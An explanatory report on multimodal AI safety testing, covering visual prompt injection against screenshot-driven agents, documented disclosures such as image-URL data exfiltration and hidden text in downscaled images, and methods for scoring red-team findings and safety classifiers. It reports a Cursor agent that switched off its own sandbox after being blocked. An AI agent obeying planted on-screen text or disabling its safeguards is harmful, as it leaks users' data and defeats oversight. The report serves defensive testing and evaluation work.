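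On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal scores without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it outscored radiologists on the held-out questions. Testers can check for this by asking each question again without the picture. If the model gives the same diagnosis, a correct answer is poor evidence that it can read the scan.

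## Hidden instructions in what an AI agent sees on screen

When a chatbot misreads a scan, harm follows only if someone acts on its answer. An AI agent takes actions itself, such as browsing websites, sending email and editing files. To do this, it has to look at pages and messages written by strangers, any of which can contain a prompt injection.

### The screenshot loop

*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting these attacks, describes web agents that work only from pictures of the screen and not from a page's underlying code. Software takes a screenshot and passes it to a vision-language model, along with the user's request and a record of the earlier steps. The model chooses one action, such as clicking a button, and the software carries it out. The software then takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. If $p$ is the prompt containing the developer's and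 the user's instructions, $h_t$ the record of earlier screenshots and actions, and $x_t$ the current screenshot, the model $\pi$ chooses the action

$$a_t = \pi(p, h_t, x_t).$$

Operator works from images of the screen, and OpenAI (2025) trained it to use a cursor and keyboard as a person would. Some other agents also read a page's text directly, so an attacker can reach them without an image.

Changing part of $x_t$ can be enough to make the model choose a different action, so an attacker does not need to change $p$ or $h_t$. On many sites, a stranger can do this with a review, an advert or a product photograph. The model has no reliable way to identify who wrote the words on screen, as is true of words in any picture.

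### From planted text to a wrong action

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a black kettle. A seller has added pale text to the product photo, instructing shopping assistants to include gift wrapping. When the agent opens the listing, its next screenshot contains this text. The model should add the kettle to the basket, but it ticks the gift-wrapping box first. The following screenshot shows the box ticked, and the record of earlier steps shows that the agent ticked it, so little in the model's input suggests that the choice was wrong. The agent goes on to the checkout, and the user pays for wrapping they did not request.

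OpenAI demonstrated an attack on the agent in its Atlas browser in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An attacker first sent the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

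The possible damage depends on what the agent can access. OpenAI's examples include forwarding tax documents to an attacker, sending money, and editing or deleting files stored online. An injection may also just make the agent give the user a wrong answer, which can be harder to notice than a missing file. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found real websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's tests, 4 of 26 models made the fraudulent payment.

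An attack can also fail partway. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed small patches of optimised pixels on the screens of open computer-using agents and followed each attack from the screenshot to its effect on the computer. Across 600 cases, the success rate was 84.5% on their first measure but 20.3% end to end. A tester who counts a success whenever the model repeats the attacker's command could overstate the danger several times over. It is better to record separately whether the model followed the planted text, whether the software carried out the action, and what changed as a result.

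### Why a content filter can miss it

A line about gift wrapping contains nothing that a moderation classifier would flag. Detecting the injection requires knowing who wrote the words and whether they fit the user's task. OpenAI gave Operator a separate monitor that checks screenshots for suspicious activity.

The user may not notice hidden instructions, because the text can be too faint to see. The Hacker News' *Open-Source Android AI Agents Could Let Invisible Screen Text Run Code* (2026) describes tests in which researchers displayed text at 2% opacity, which they say is below what people typically notice. All six vision models read it in at least 18 of 20 trials, and four read it every time. The researchers also placed text in the corners of a phone's display, where the casing covers the pixels but a screenshot still includes them.

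A user who watches the screen can catch a wrong action without seeing what caused it, but only if the agent stops before important steps and the user reads what it proposes to do.

### The GPT-4V demonstrations of October 2023

GPT-4V only answered questions about uploaded images, but early users soon showed that it would follow instructions written in those images. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, collected several examples that people had posted online. Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square but contained off-white text, and the model responded by announcing a sale at a cosmetics shop. Daniel Feldman hid a line on a CV that made the model recommend hiring the candidate. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* reported that his attack did not always work, because it depended on exactly where he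 put the words.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed that a picture could also make ChatGPT leak data. He uploaded a cartoon with instructions in its speech bubbles, and the model wrote a link to an image on his server, with a summary of the user's conversation in the web address. ChatGPT loaded the image automatically, which sent him the summary.

Goodside and Feldman published their examples directly, and neither Willison nor The Decoder mentions a reply from OpenAI. The Decoder concluded that the company had apparently not considered low-contrast text. Rehberger had reported the route his data escaped through months earlier. His blog post *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* dates the report to 9 April 2023 and says OpenAI classified it as "won't fix". Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat and fixed it in May 2023 by restricting which images the page could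 load.

OpenAI released its first fix in December 2023, eight months after the report. The ChatGPT website began checking each address before loading an image from it. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger called this a step in the right direction. But he could still leak text a few characters at a time, and the iPhone app did not check addresses. OpenAI did not explain how it decided which addresses were safe, so he had to guess the rule from the results.

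OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and later published a paper on how it works. As Rehberger explains in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT can open addresses that OpenAI's web crawler has already found or that the user has typed, but it treats a new address that the model composes as unsafe. An attacker can no longer steal private data just by getting the model to write it into a new address, though Rehberger and OpenAI both acknowledge that slow leaks remain possible. This system-level fix limits what an injection can steal but doesn't stop the model from obeying instructions in an image.

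### Text that appears when an image shrinks

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that an attacker can hide text in an image so that it becomes legible only when the image is shrunk. Many products shrink large images before passing them to the model, so the model can receive text that a user wouldn't see even by inspecting the original closely. Shrinking combines groups of neighbouring pixels into single ones, and some pixels affect the result more than others. The attacker adjusts those pixels to make the words appear in the smaller version.

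Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports that this attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's website and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI agent. In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a tool for using Google's Gemini models from a command line. The hidden words made the model email the user's calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications, without asking the user for confirmation.

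Google disputed that this was a flaw in its product. It acknowledged the research but said that the attack required users to override its default safety settings, according to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of a news report. Trail of Bits describes the setting that approved every action as part of the default configuration for the Zapier connection. Both accounts can be true, because Zapier's default may have switched off Google's safeguard without the user realising. Google's reply also doesn't address the fact that Vertex AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, displayed the original image while the model received the small one. Neither account reports any change by Google.

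Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image as the model receives it. Its more important recommendation is that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. A test that gives the model small images directly would miss this failure.

### Faint text in browser screenshots

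Two months later, Chaikin and Sahib, researchers at the browser maker Brave, published *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, which described an attack on Comet, the search company Perplexity's AI browser. Comet let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask its assistant about it. The researchers hid instructions in pale blue text on a yellow background. The assistant treated them as commands and could then misuse its control of the browser, including any account the user was logged in to.

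Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice the next day that it would publish, and published on 21 October. Those 20 days were far fewer than the 90 that Longpre and colleagues describe as usual. Brave's timeline lists no reply or fix, and Willison (2025) wrote that he could not tell whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Perplexity's security team published a post on 22 October calling malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry, according to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Perplexity had been more specific about an earlier flaw that Brave disclosed in August, saying that the two companies had worked together to fix it.

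The October post also covered Fellou, another AI browser, which Brave had contacted on 20 August. Fellou resisted hidden text better but could follow visible instructions on a page as soon as the user asked it to go there. Brave's timeline shows no reply from Fellou either.

Brave had a commercial interest in these findings because it was developing its own browsing agent, as Chaikin and Sahib disclosed in *Agentic Browser Security*, their first post on Comet. The demonstrations are still real, but the October post gives no success rates, so it can't be used to compare Comet with other browsers.

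Perplexity had also paid outsiders to attack Comet before its launch in July 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the firm's April 2025 audit. Using four kinds of planted text, the firm could make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. Perplexity's head of security says in the report that the work helped the company close these gaps before launch.

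Brave still found new ways to attack Comet within months. Fixing the flaws an audit finds doesn't show that there are no others. Small details can also decide whether an attack works. When Trail of Bits made trivial corrections to the wording of one planted message, the assistant recognised it as a fraud. A tester who had tried only the corrected version might have reported that Comet resisted the attack.

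### Cases from 2026

The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026, Davison reported in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that instructions that the security company DeepKeep hid in images worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack, but Davison includes no reply from either company.

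The researchers who tested faint text on phones also attacked five open-source agents that operate Android apps. Each agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks. The researchers got four of the agents to run a program on the computer that controlled the phone, succeeding in all 20 trials on each. They had no evidence that anyone had used these methods outside a controlled test. They emailed the maintainers of the affected projects before publishing and received no answer. When The Hacker News checked on 17 July, the vulnerabilities were still in the code.

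The most recent case concerns Cursor, an AI coding assistant with a built-in browser. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reported on 29 October that the security firm Forever Security had built a web page that hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer only had to press Enter. When Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what programs can do, blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. In the test, the command only opened a calculator, and the attack did not succeed every time.

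A command behind a button would not normally appear in a screenshot, so the agent probably read it from the page's text. The case still matters for agents that work from images, because two safeguards failed after the agent accepted the command. The confirmation request was too easy to approve, and the agent could turn off its own sandbox. Forever Security reported the flaw on 10 September. Cursor patched it on 1 October but never replied to the researchers.

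### What OpenAI withheld about ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that combined Operator's visual browser with research tools, a terminal for running code and access to users' files. Several cybersecurity organisations tested it for prompt injection, as did OpenAI's own staff. They concentrated on attacks that could extract data. OpenAI left the attacks and the resulting changes out of the card "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers".

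The card lists some of the safeguards, such as asking users to confirm certain actions and disabling ChatGPT's memory. It also gives robustness scores for the model alone, some of them based on scenarios from red teaming. But it does not name the firms or specify how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded against the complete product, or whether the same attacks failed after the fixes. It also doesn't specify whether anyone tried attacks that used text in images. The card is therefore good evidence that outside testing took place, but it gives little indication of how well the product withstood the attacks.

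OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping working attacks secret. Planted text takes almost no effort to copy, and one successful version might work on many users. A fix may stop the reported wording but not a close variant. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". An attack can also affect other companies' products, as Rehberger's did.

He found ways around OpenAI's address check even though OpenAI had not explained how it worked, but the secrecy made it harder for him to judge whether the fix was complete. Once OpenAI explained the method, outsiders could discuss exactly which gaps it left.

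Delaying publication can address much of the concern about misuse. Brave held back its report of a flaw in another browser, Opera Neon, at the vendor's request and published it later. Perplexity let Trail of Bits publish details of the firm's attacks on Comet ten months after the audit. OpenAI released the resignation-letter demonstration after updating the Atlas agent. Publishing before a fix is harder to defend. Trail of Bits released its image-scaling findings together with software for making the attacks. The software helps other testers but also saves attackers work.

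OpenAI could immediately publish the details missing from its card, such as the firms' names and the attack success rate before and after the fixes, because they would not reveal how to repeat an attack.

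## Turning reports into repeatable tests

A red-teaming exercise leaves the developer with images, conversations and comments from people who mostly worked separately. Several reports may describe the same weakness, and some may describe behaviour the developer intended. Staff have to sort the reports before they can build tests to run on every new checkpoint.

### Confirming a failure and judging its severity

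Suppose a tester uploads the emblem of a little-known hate group and asks for a poem about it, and the model writes one full of praise, as GPT-4V sometimes did. Staff first repeat the request using the tester's report form, with the filters on and then off. Outside testers can help with this step if they can see which safeguard stopped them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how four private red-teaming organisations used a testing interface that showed them this, and how OpenAI asked them for complete records of their attacks so that its staff could reproduce them.

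Staff then check whether a policy covers the answer. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI draws on its usage policies, the categories of its moderation service, and the Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. Praise for a hate group would break such rules, but a factual history of the emblem would not. If no policy applies, staff first have to decide what the policy should be.

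Testers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable. A developer should keep the reports it rejects and record why, so that later reviewers can tell a disagreement over policy from a failure that nobody fixed. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that developers enforce some policies by monitoring accounts, and testing a single answer can't show whether that monitoring works. For example, a hundred requests to describe photographs of the same stranger may point to stalking, even if each request seems harmless on its own. Testing that policy would require a simulated account with a history of requests.

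Testers often rate the severity of what they find, but each sees only a few failures. Staff can compare ratings across reports and raise one if the same attack works on many subjects. When OpenAI graded jailbreaks for Astra, it measured how much forbidden help an attack got from the model, and then whether the model could still do the work well while under attack. A jailbreak that muddles the model's answers is less dangerous than one that leaves its abilities intact. An image so distorted that the model can follow only half of the request in it would also be less dangerous.

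The four organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but this does not rule out jailbreaks that fell short of those criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added mitigations for them.

### Grouping reports and writing variants

Three testers might report poems about three different emblems. These reports probably show the same weakness, since a picture replaces the group's name in each. Staff should label each report with both its subject, such as hate, and its mechanism, such as a picture in place of a word. If they label only the subject, they may put the emblems together with screenshots of typed hate speech, which need a different fix.

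A single emblem makes a poor test, because a developer could train the model to recognise only that emblem. Staff therefore write variants that use other emblems, ask for a song or a speech, or put the request in another language. They should also write harmless versions, such as a request for a poem about a football club's badge, to check that a fix does not make the model refuse every question about a symbol.

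OpenAI used testers' prompts in this way for DALL-E 3, an image generator. Those tests used only typed prompts, but the method also applies to vision-language models. Ahmad and colleagues report that open-ended red teaming found gaps in three areas: images that could spread misinformation, jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit images, and images of self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these subjects for automated tests and had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' own.

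In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether this language model either refused a forbidden request or rewrote it enough to remove the problem. The check covered only the language model's text, so it could miss a harmless-sounding prompt that still produced a harmful image.

Ahmad and colleagues do not report how many prompts GPT-4 wrote or how often its verdicts matched a person's. Both matter to anyone copying the method. The variants a model writes may stay close to the wording of the seeds or drift until the request is no longer harmful, so someone who knows the subject should read at least a sample of them.

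Some findings are easier to reuse as a technique than as a seed. If a tester shows that the model obeys requests in screenshots, staff can turn every forbidden request they already have into a screenshot, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. A developer with 200 requests and five styles of lettering would get 1,000 test images from one report. OpenAI used a similar technique with text to test ChatGPT agent, inserting known jailbreaks into requests from its existing safety tests.

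Other findings call for a new kind of test. GPT-4's testers found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as base64. OpenAI's researchers then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could recover it.

### Defining the right answer

For a plainly forbidden request, a test can count refusals. Other tests need a correct answer, which policy sometimes determines. OpenAI measured GPT-4V's accuracy on five-option multiple-choice questions, including questions that asked the model to identify a person in a photograph. OpenAI did not want the model to identify people, so it trained the model to refuse these questions and aimed for low accuracy, which it brought down to 0%.

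A test that uses medical scans needs a diagnosis from a clinician or a laboratory, and a rule for answers that are partly right. If the model names the correct injury but puts it on the wrong side of the body, the test should count that as a failure. A prompt-injection test also has to record whether the agent finished the user's task. Otherwise an agent that stops work whenever it sees suspicious text would get a perfect score.

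A refusal can also be a wrong answer. ChatGPT agent scored lower than OpenAI's earlier o3 model on some questions in a test of social bias, largely because OpenAI marked it wrong for declining to answer when the question contained all the information it needed.

### Keeping some cases out of training

Developers often use red-team findings to train the model as well as to test it. If they use the same cases for both, a high score may show only that the model has learned those cases. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI took two sets of prompt-injection tests from the data it used for training. It acknowledged that these tests did not measure how well the model would handle new attacks.

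When many cases are variants of one report, it is safer to hold back whole groups for testing, including all their pictures, than to pick cases at random. If nine versions of the emblem request go into training and the tenth goes into the test, the model has already trained on nearly the same case. Ideally, the test also includes some mechanisms that never appear in training. OpenAI made GPT-4V's tests and some of its training examples by the same method, replacing words with pictures, but the GPT-4V card does not explain how the company kept the two sets apart.

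OpenAI used AI models to write text jailbreaks for Astra. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that had not produced any of Astra's training data, which makes the test a better check on whether the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That comparison is biased against the older model, because the attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. Any test built from successful attacks has this bias. Suppose testers report 100 attacks, each of which works one time in ten. If staff run each attack once more on the same model, about 90 will fail without any fix. The developer therefore needs to run the finished test on the old checkpoint and use that score as the baseline, not the testers' original results.

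### Four ways to score a test

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 harmful requests. The model declines 80, answers 15 harmlessly and gives forbidden help with 5. It also declines 10 of 100 harmless requests. The table compares its scores with those of a model that refuses everything.

| Metric | What it measures | This model | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests that the model declines | 80% | 100% |
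| Safe completion rate | Share of responses that do not break the safety policy | 95% | 100% |
| Attack success rate, one attempt | Share of attacks that produce the forbidden result | 5% | 0% |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model declines | 10% | 100% |

The 15 harmless answers explain the gap between the first two rows. They might include general safety advice or a reply from a model that misread the picture. A refusal rate counts them as failures to refuse, while a safe completion rate counts them as successes, even if an answer was harmless only because the model could not read the request. OpenAI's current version of this metric also covers an agent's actions, since an agent could write a harmless reply after taking a forbidden action.

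A developer should publish the over-refusal rate next to the others because it is the only one that shows what is wrong with a model that refuses everything. OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's jailbreak scores may be high because this smaller model tends to refuse more requests of all kinds.

Over-refusal can also differ between subjects. OpenAI found that Astra was generally less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. But when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on, 95.3% of benign biology requests got through, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused more of the harmful requests, 82.9% compared with 66.2%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many biologists ask legitimate questions and how dangerous the answers that still get through are.

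### How graders err

People can read a few hundred answers, but a developer that tests every checkpoint usually needs software to score them. OpenAI used language models to grade ChatGPT agent's responses to forbidden requests. These graders can miss harmful answers or flag safe ones. Wrong flags matter more as models improve, because harmful answers become rarer and wrong flags make up a larger share of the reported failures. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a grader that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones will report about 29 failures, of which about 20 are mistakes.

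OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before taking certain actions. The agent scored 91.0%, but OpenAI found that many of the apparent failures were errors in the test and that the true rate was higher.

The reference answers can be wrong too. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ChatGPT agent answered 91.4% correctly and o3 with web browsing answered 95.4% correctly. OpenAI's staff looked into the difference and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the reference answers, such as facts that may be wrong on Wikipedia.

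Images make automated grading harder. A grader given only the text cannot judge an answer to "How do I use this on my brother?" because it lacks the photograph. Even with the photograph, it may fail to recognise an obscure emblem that the model being tested also missed. Giving the grader a written description of each test image, checked by a specialist, would help with both problems. People should also read every answer that the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes.

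### OpenAI's image-input tests

OpenAI introduced a set of image tests alongside ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Each test combines text and an image in a request that the model should not fulfil, and the score is the safe completion rate. OpenAI compared the agent with o3 in six categories. A year later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave results for four of those categories.

| Category | o3 (2025 card) | ChatGPT agent (2025 card) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026 card) |
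|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 93.1% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Extremism | 95.8% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| Illicit activity | 97.1% | 99.0% | Not reported |
| Attack planning | 100.0% | 99.5% | Not reported |
| Self-harm | 98.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Erotic content | 98.2% | 99.4% | 98.6% |

ChatGPT agent did better than o3 in every category except attack planning. Its biggest gain was on hate, where the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to 2.1%. The GPT-5.6 Sol column is harder to compare with the others because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test data over time and warns against comparing scores from different system cards. The drop on extremism from 99.1% to 97.5% may therefore come from a change in the test rather than in the models.

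OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same tests. Its score on hate was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Sol's score of 99.9% in July had left almost no room for improvement. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released later that month, performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, but significantly better on erotic content.

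For GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI ran its content safety tests without system-level safeguards. The scores therefore measure the models alone, and a filter in the finished product might catch some of the remaining unsafe answers. The results are grouped only by subject, so a reader cannot tell whether the failures came from text in an image or from a picture that replaced a word. Because the scores are so close to 100%, the tests are more useful for detecting that a new model is worse than for showing which of two good models is safer. OpenAI has retired some of its older text tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them.

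The 2025 card's prompt-injection scores for the agent's visual browser also cover the model alone. They show how often it resisted the planted instruction.

| Planted instruction | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do something irrelevant to the task | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

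ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but the o3 version of Operator was better at resisting data theft, a difference that a single average would have hidden. The weakest scores were for the attacks that could do the most damage, so the developer has a reason to concentrate on those.

### What a perfect score can show

OpenAI's target was for GPT-4V and its refusal system to refuse 100% of the test screenshots, but the company did not report how many screenshots there were. The strength of the result as evidence depends on that number.

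If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes all 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%.

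Variants weaken this guarantee because they are not independent. Suppose the 300 screenshots are ten variants from each of 30 reports, and the model treats all variants of a report alike. The developer then has only 30 independent results, and the true failure rate could be nearly 10%. This is another reason to record which group each test belongs to.

The formula also applies only to requests like those in the test. A perfect score on screenshots of English print does not limit how often the model might fail on handwriting or Slovenian. Similarly, Astra never attacked two servers planted as bait during a test with very hard hacking tasks, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that the model would respect every restriction elsewhere.

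### What 15 attempts say about one

A real attacker can try again after a failure, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injections selected from its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena. They covered coding, software tool use and computer use, so not all of them would have reached the model through an image. OpenAI reports estimated attack success rates over 15 attempts per scenario of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had safeguards switched on, but OpenAI does not specify whether Sol had the same ones, so the improvement may not come entirely from the model.

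If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success and did not depend on the others, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

$$1-(1-p)^{15}.$$

Setting this to 0.085 for Astra gives $p \approx 0.6\%$, and setting it to 0.27 for Sol gives $p \approx 2.1\%$. An attacker who can keep trying therefore has a substantial chance of success even when the rate for one attempt looks negligible.

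Real attempts are unlikely to fit these assumptions. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and an attack that has failed 14 times on one scenario will probably fail again. In the extreme case, attacks would always work on 8.5% of the scenarios and never on the rest. Astra's success rate would then be 8.5% for a single attempt as well as for 15, and the single-attempt rate would be about 14 times the figure from the formula. The assumptions also fail if an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts become more likely to succeed than the first.

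The difference matters most for predicting what a more persistent attacker could do. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Astra's rate would rise to about 45% after 100 tries. In the extreme case, it would stay at 8.5%, and the developer could remove the danger by fixing a small number of scenarios. Gray Swan also measured success within one and ten attempts, and those measurements are a better guide than the formula to how quickly the risk grows. Results for each scenario would show which ones to fix first.

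## Fixing a finding with filters around the model

Once a developer has a repeatable test for a failure, a filter is often the quickest fix because it doesn't require retraining the model. In 2023, OpenAI used a filter against attacks on GPT-4V that put text in images. Later filters check the picture as well as the words because of that filter's weaknesses.

### GPT-4V's text filter

OpenAI ran uploaded images through an OCR tool to catch forbidden questions written in them, such as one about building a bomb. A moderation classifier then scored the extracted text, in addition to the checks on what the user had typed. A filter of this kind gives the text a score $s_c$ for each category of harm $c$, such as violence or hate, and blocks the request if

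$$s_c(\mathrm{OCR}(x)) \ge \tau_c \quad \text{for at least one } c,$$

where $x$ is the image and $\tau_c$ is the limit the developer has set for that category. Otherwise it passes the original image and the typed message to the model.

The classifier receives only the extracted words, while the model receives the whole picture, so an attack can get through if it relies on something the extracted words leave out. OpenAI did not publish the filter's accuracy. The 100% refusal rate on screenshots included the model's own refusals, so it doesn't show how many the filter would have caught alone.

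### Where each step fails

The OCR tool has to read text at least as well as the model does. The tests on Android agents showed that vision-language models can read very faint print, which OCR software may miss. Handwriting, poster lettering and less common languages can cause the same problem. Text can also get through if the tool checks the full-size upload and the product then shrinks the picture, because some words may appear only in the smaller version. The developer can prevent this by running OCR on the exact image that the model receives.

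Next, the classifier has to recognise the extracted words as harmful. When Gong and colleagues tested this defence against their FigStep attack, OCR software recognised the text about 89% of the time, but the two classifiers flagged only 30% and 40% of it as harmful. One was OpenAI's public moderation model, which had no category for instructions on wrongdoing until September 2024. The researchers appear to have used an earlier version, which may explain part of the result.

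The filter catches an attack only if OCR reads the text in the image and the classifier then flags it. If OCR reads 90% of the attack images and the classifier flags 90% of the text it receives from them, the filter catches 81% of the attacks.

Harm can also depend on context missing from the extracted words. A screenshot of a death threat might come from someone who wants help reporting it to the police, and a stricter limit would block that person along with the people making threats. A user can also split a request between the typed prompt and the image so that neither part scores highly.

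Finally, the OCR tool has no text to extract when the meaning comes from what the picture shows, as with the photograph of a knife that made a harmless question harmful.

Gong and colleagues also tried adding random noise to images to make them harder to read. The attack's success rate fell by no more than six percentage points on any of three models, and each model answered one or two fewer of 30 ordinary questions correctly. The noise hardly affected the attack because the letters were large and stood out from the background.

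### Classifiers that read the picture and the words together

Newer filters use a vision-language model as the classifier. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first, which Meta built by training an existing model to label conversations as safe or unsafe and to list the categories of harm involved. The filter can check the user's request before the main model sees it, or the request and the answer together afterwards.

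Three numbers measure how well such a classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

In Meta's own test, Llama Guard 3 Vision had a recall of 62.3% on requests and 91.6% on answers. Chi and colleagues explain that requests with images are often ambiguous. If a user uploads a photo of several objects and asks how to buy "this", the classifier can't tell which object the user means, but the answer usually makes it clear.

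Checking answers also has the advantage of letting through a safe reply to a dangerous question, whereas a filter on requests stops the model from replying at all. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for the next version, reports that in some internal tests, filtering requests prevented more violations than filtering answers but also led to more refusals.

| Classifier | What it checked | Recall | False alarms |
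|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Requests | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Answers | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Answers, one image | 41% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Answers, several images | 61% | 9% |

The newer version scored much lower, but on a different test. Meta also ran the older classifier on the newer test, where its recall with one image was about 31%, 10 percentage points lower than Llama Guard 4's. The older classifier had caught 92% of harmful answers in another of Meta's tests.

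Results from outside Meta are closer to the lower figure. They are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 100. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 93.8 on answers in Meta's first test, but *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) lists a score of 41.4 on answers from a public collection of conversations with images. On a set of harmful images without text, the classifier scored 0.48, although Meta had warned that it was not meant for judging images alone.

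Companies also define harm differently, which makes published scores hard to compare. Meta's classifier treats any attempt to identify a real person in a photograph as unsafe, even if the name is wrong. A developer with a different policy would count some of those flags as false alarms. Before relying on a filter, developers should test it on their own red-team findings and on ordinary traffic from their product.

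### What the classifiers leave out

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a classifier that judges a single image against a written policy. It gives a score instead of a yes or no, so developers can choose their own cutoff. Google tested it on sexual, dangerous and violent images. Recall was between 90% and 92%, while precision ranged from 80% for violence to 96% for dangerous content. Google generated the test images with the same kind of software that produced part of the training data, which may have made the test easier. On an outside collection that Google relabelled to fit its policies, the classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless images as dangerous and 4% as violent.

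Google says the classifier does not cover harm that comes from combining a picture with words written over it. The classifier also cannot follow a conversation. It could stop a user from uploading a gory photograph, but it is not a reliable fix for a text-in-image attack.

OpenAI's public classifier has a similar gap. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced that the classifier could score images, alone or with text, in six categories covering violence, self-harm and sexual content. Two years later, OpenAI's guide for developers still lists hate, harassment and instructions for illegal acts as text-only. The classifier scores any image submitted without text as 0 in all of these categories. To check a screenshot of a question about shoplifting, a developer has to extract the words with OCR and submit them as text, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4V.

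The published accuracy figures also cover only text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a score of 0.747 out of 1 for illegal acts, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all possible thresholds.

Several recent classifiers combine more of these abilities. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA classifier that reads the request, one image and the answer together, and accepts a policy written by the developer. On two public collections of unsafe requests with images, its average F1 was 81, compared with 68 for the best alternative tested. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small classifier that answers a developer's plain-language question about the content, and reports an average F1 of 83.8 on tests with images. After a red-team finding, a developer could add a newly adopted hate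 symbol to the written policy, though the classifier would still have to recognise the symbol.

False alarms remain a problem even when capable models are used as filters. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested filters on harmless questions phrased like jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37% of those that combined text with visual input, and MiMo-V2.5 flagged 15%. The paper also tested requests whose harmful parts had been replaced with meaningless content, and Qwen3-Omni-30B still flagged 19% of the versions that combined text and an image. These filters were partly reacting to the form of a request instead of its content.

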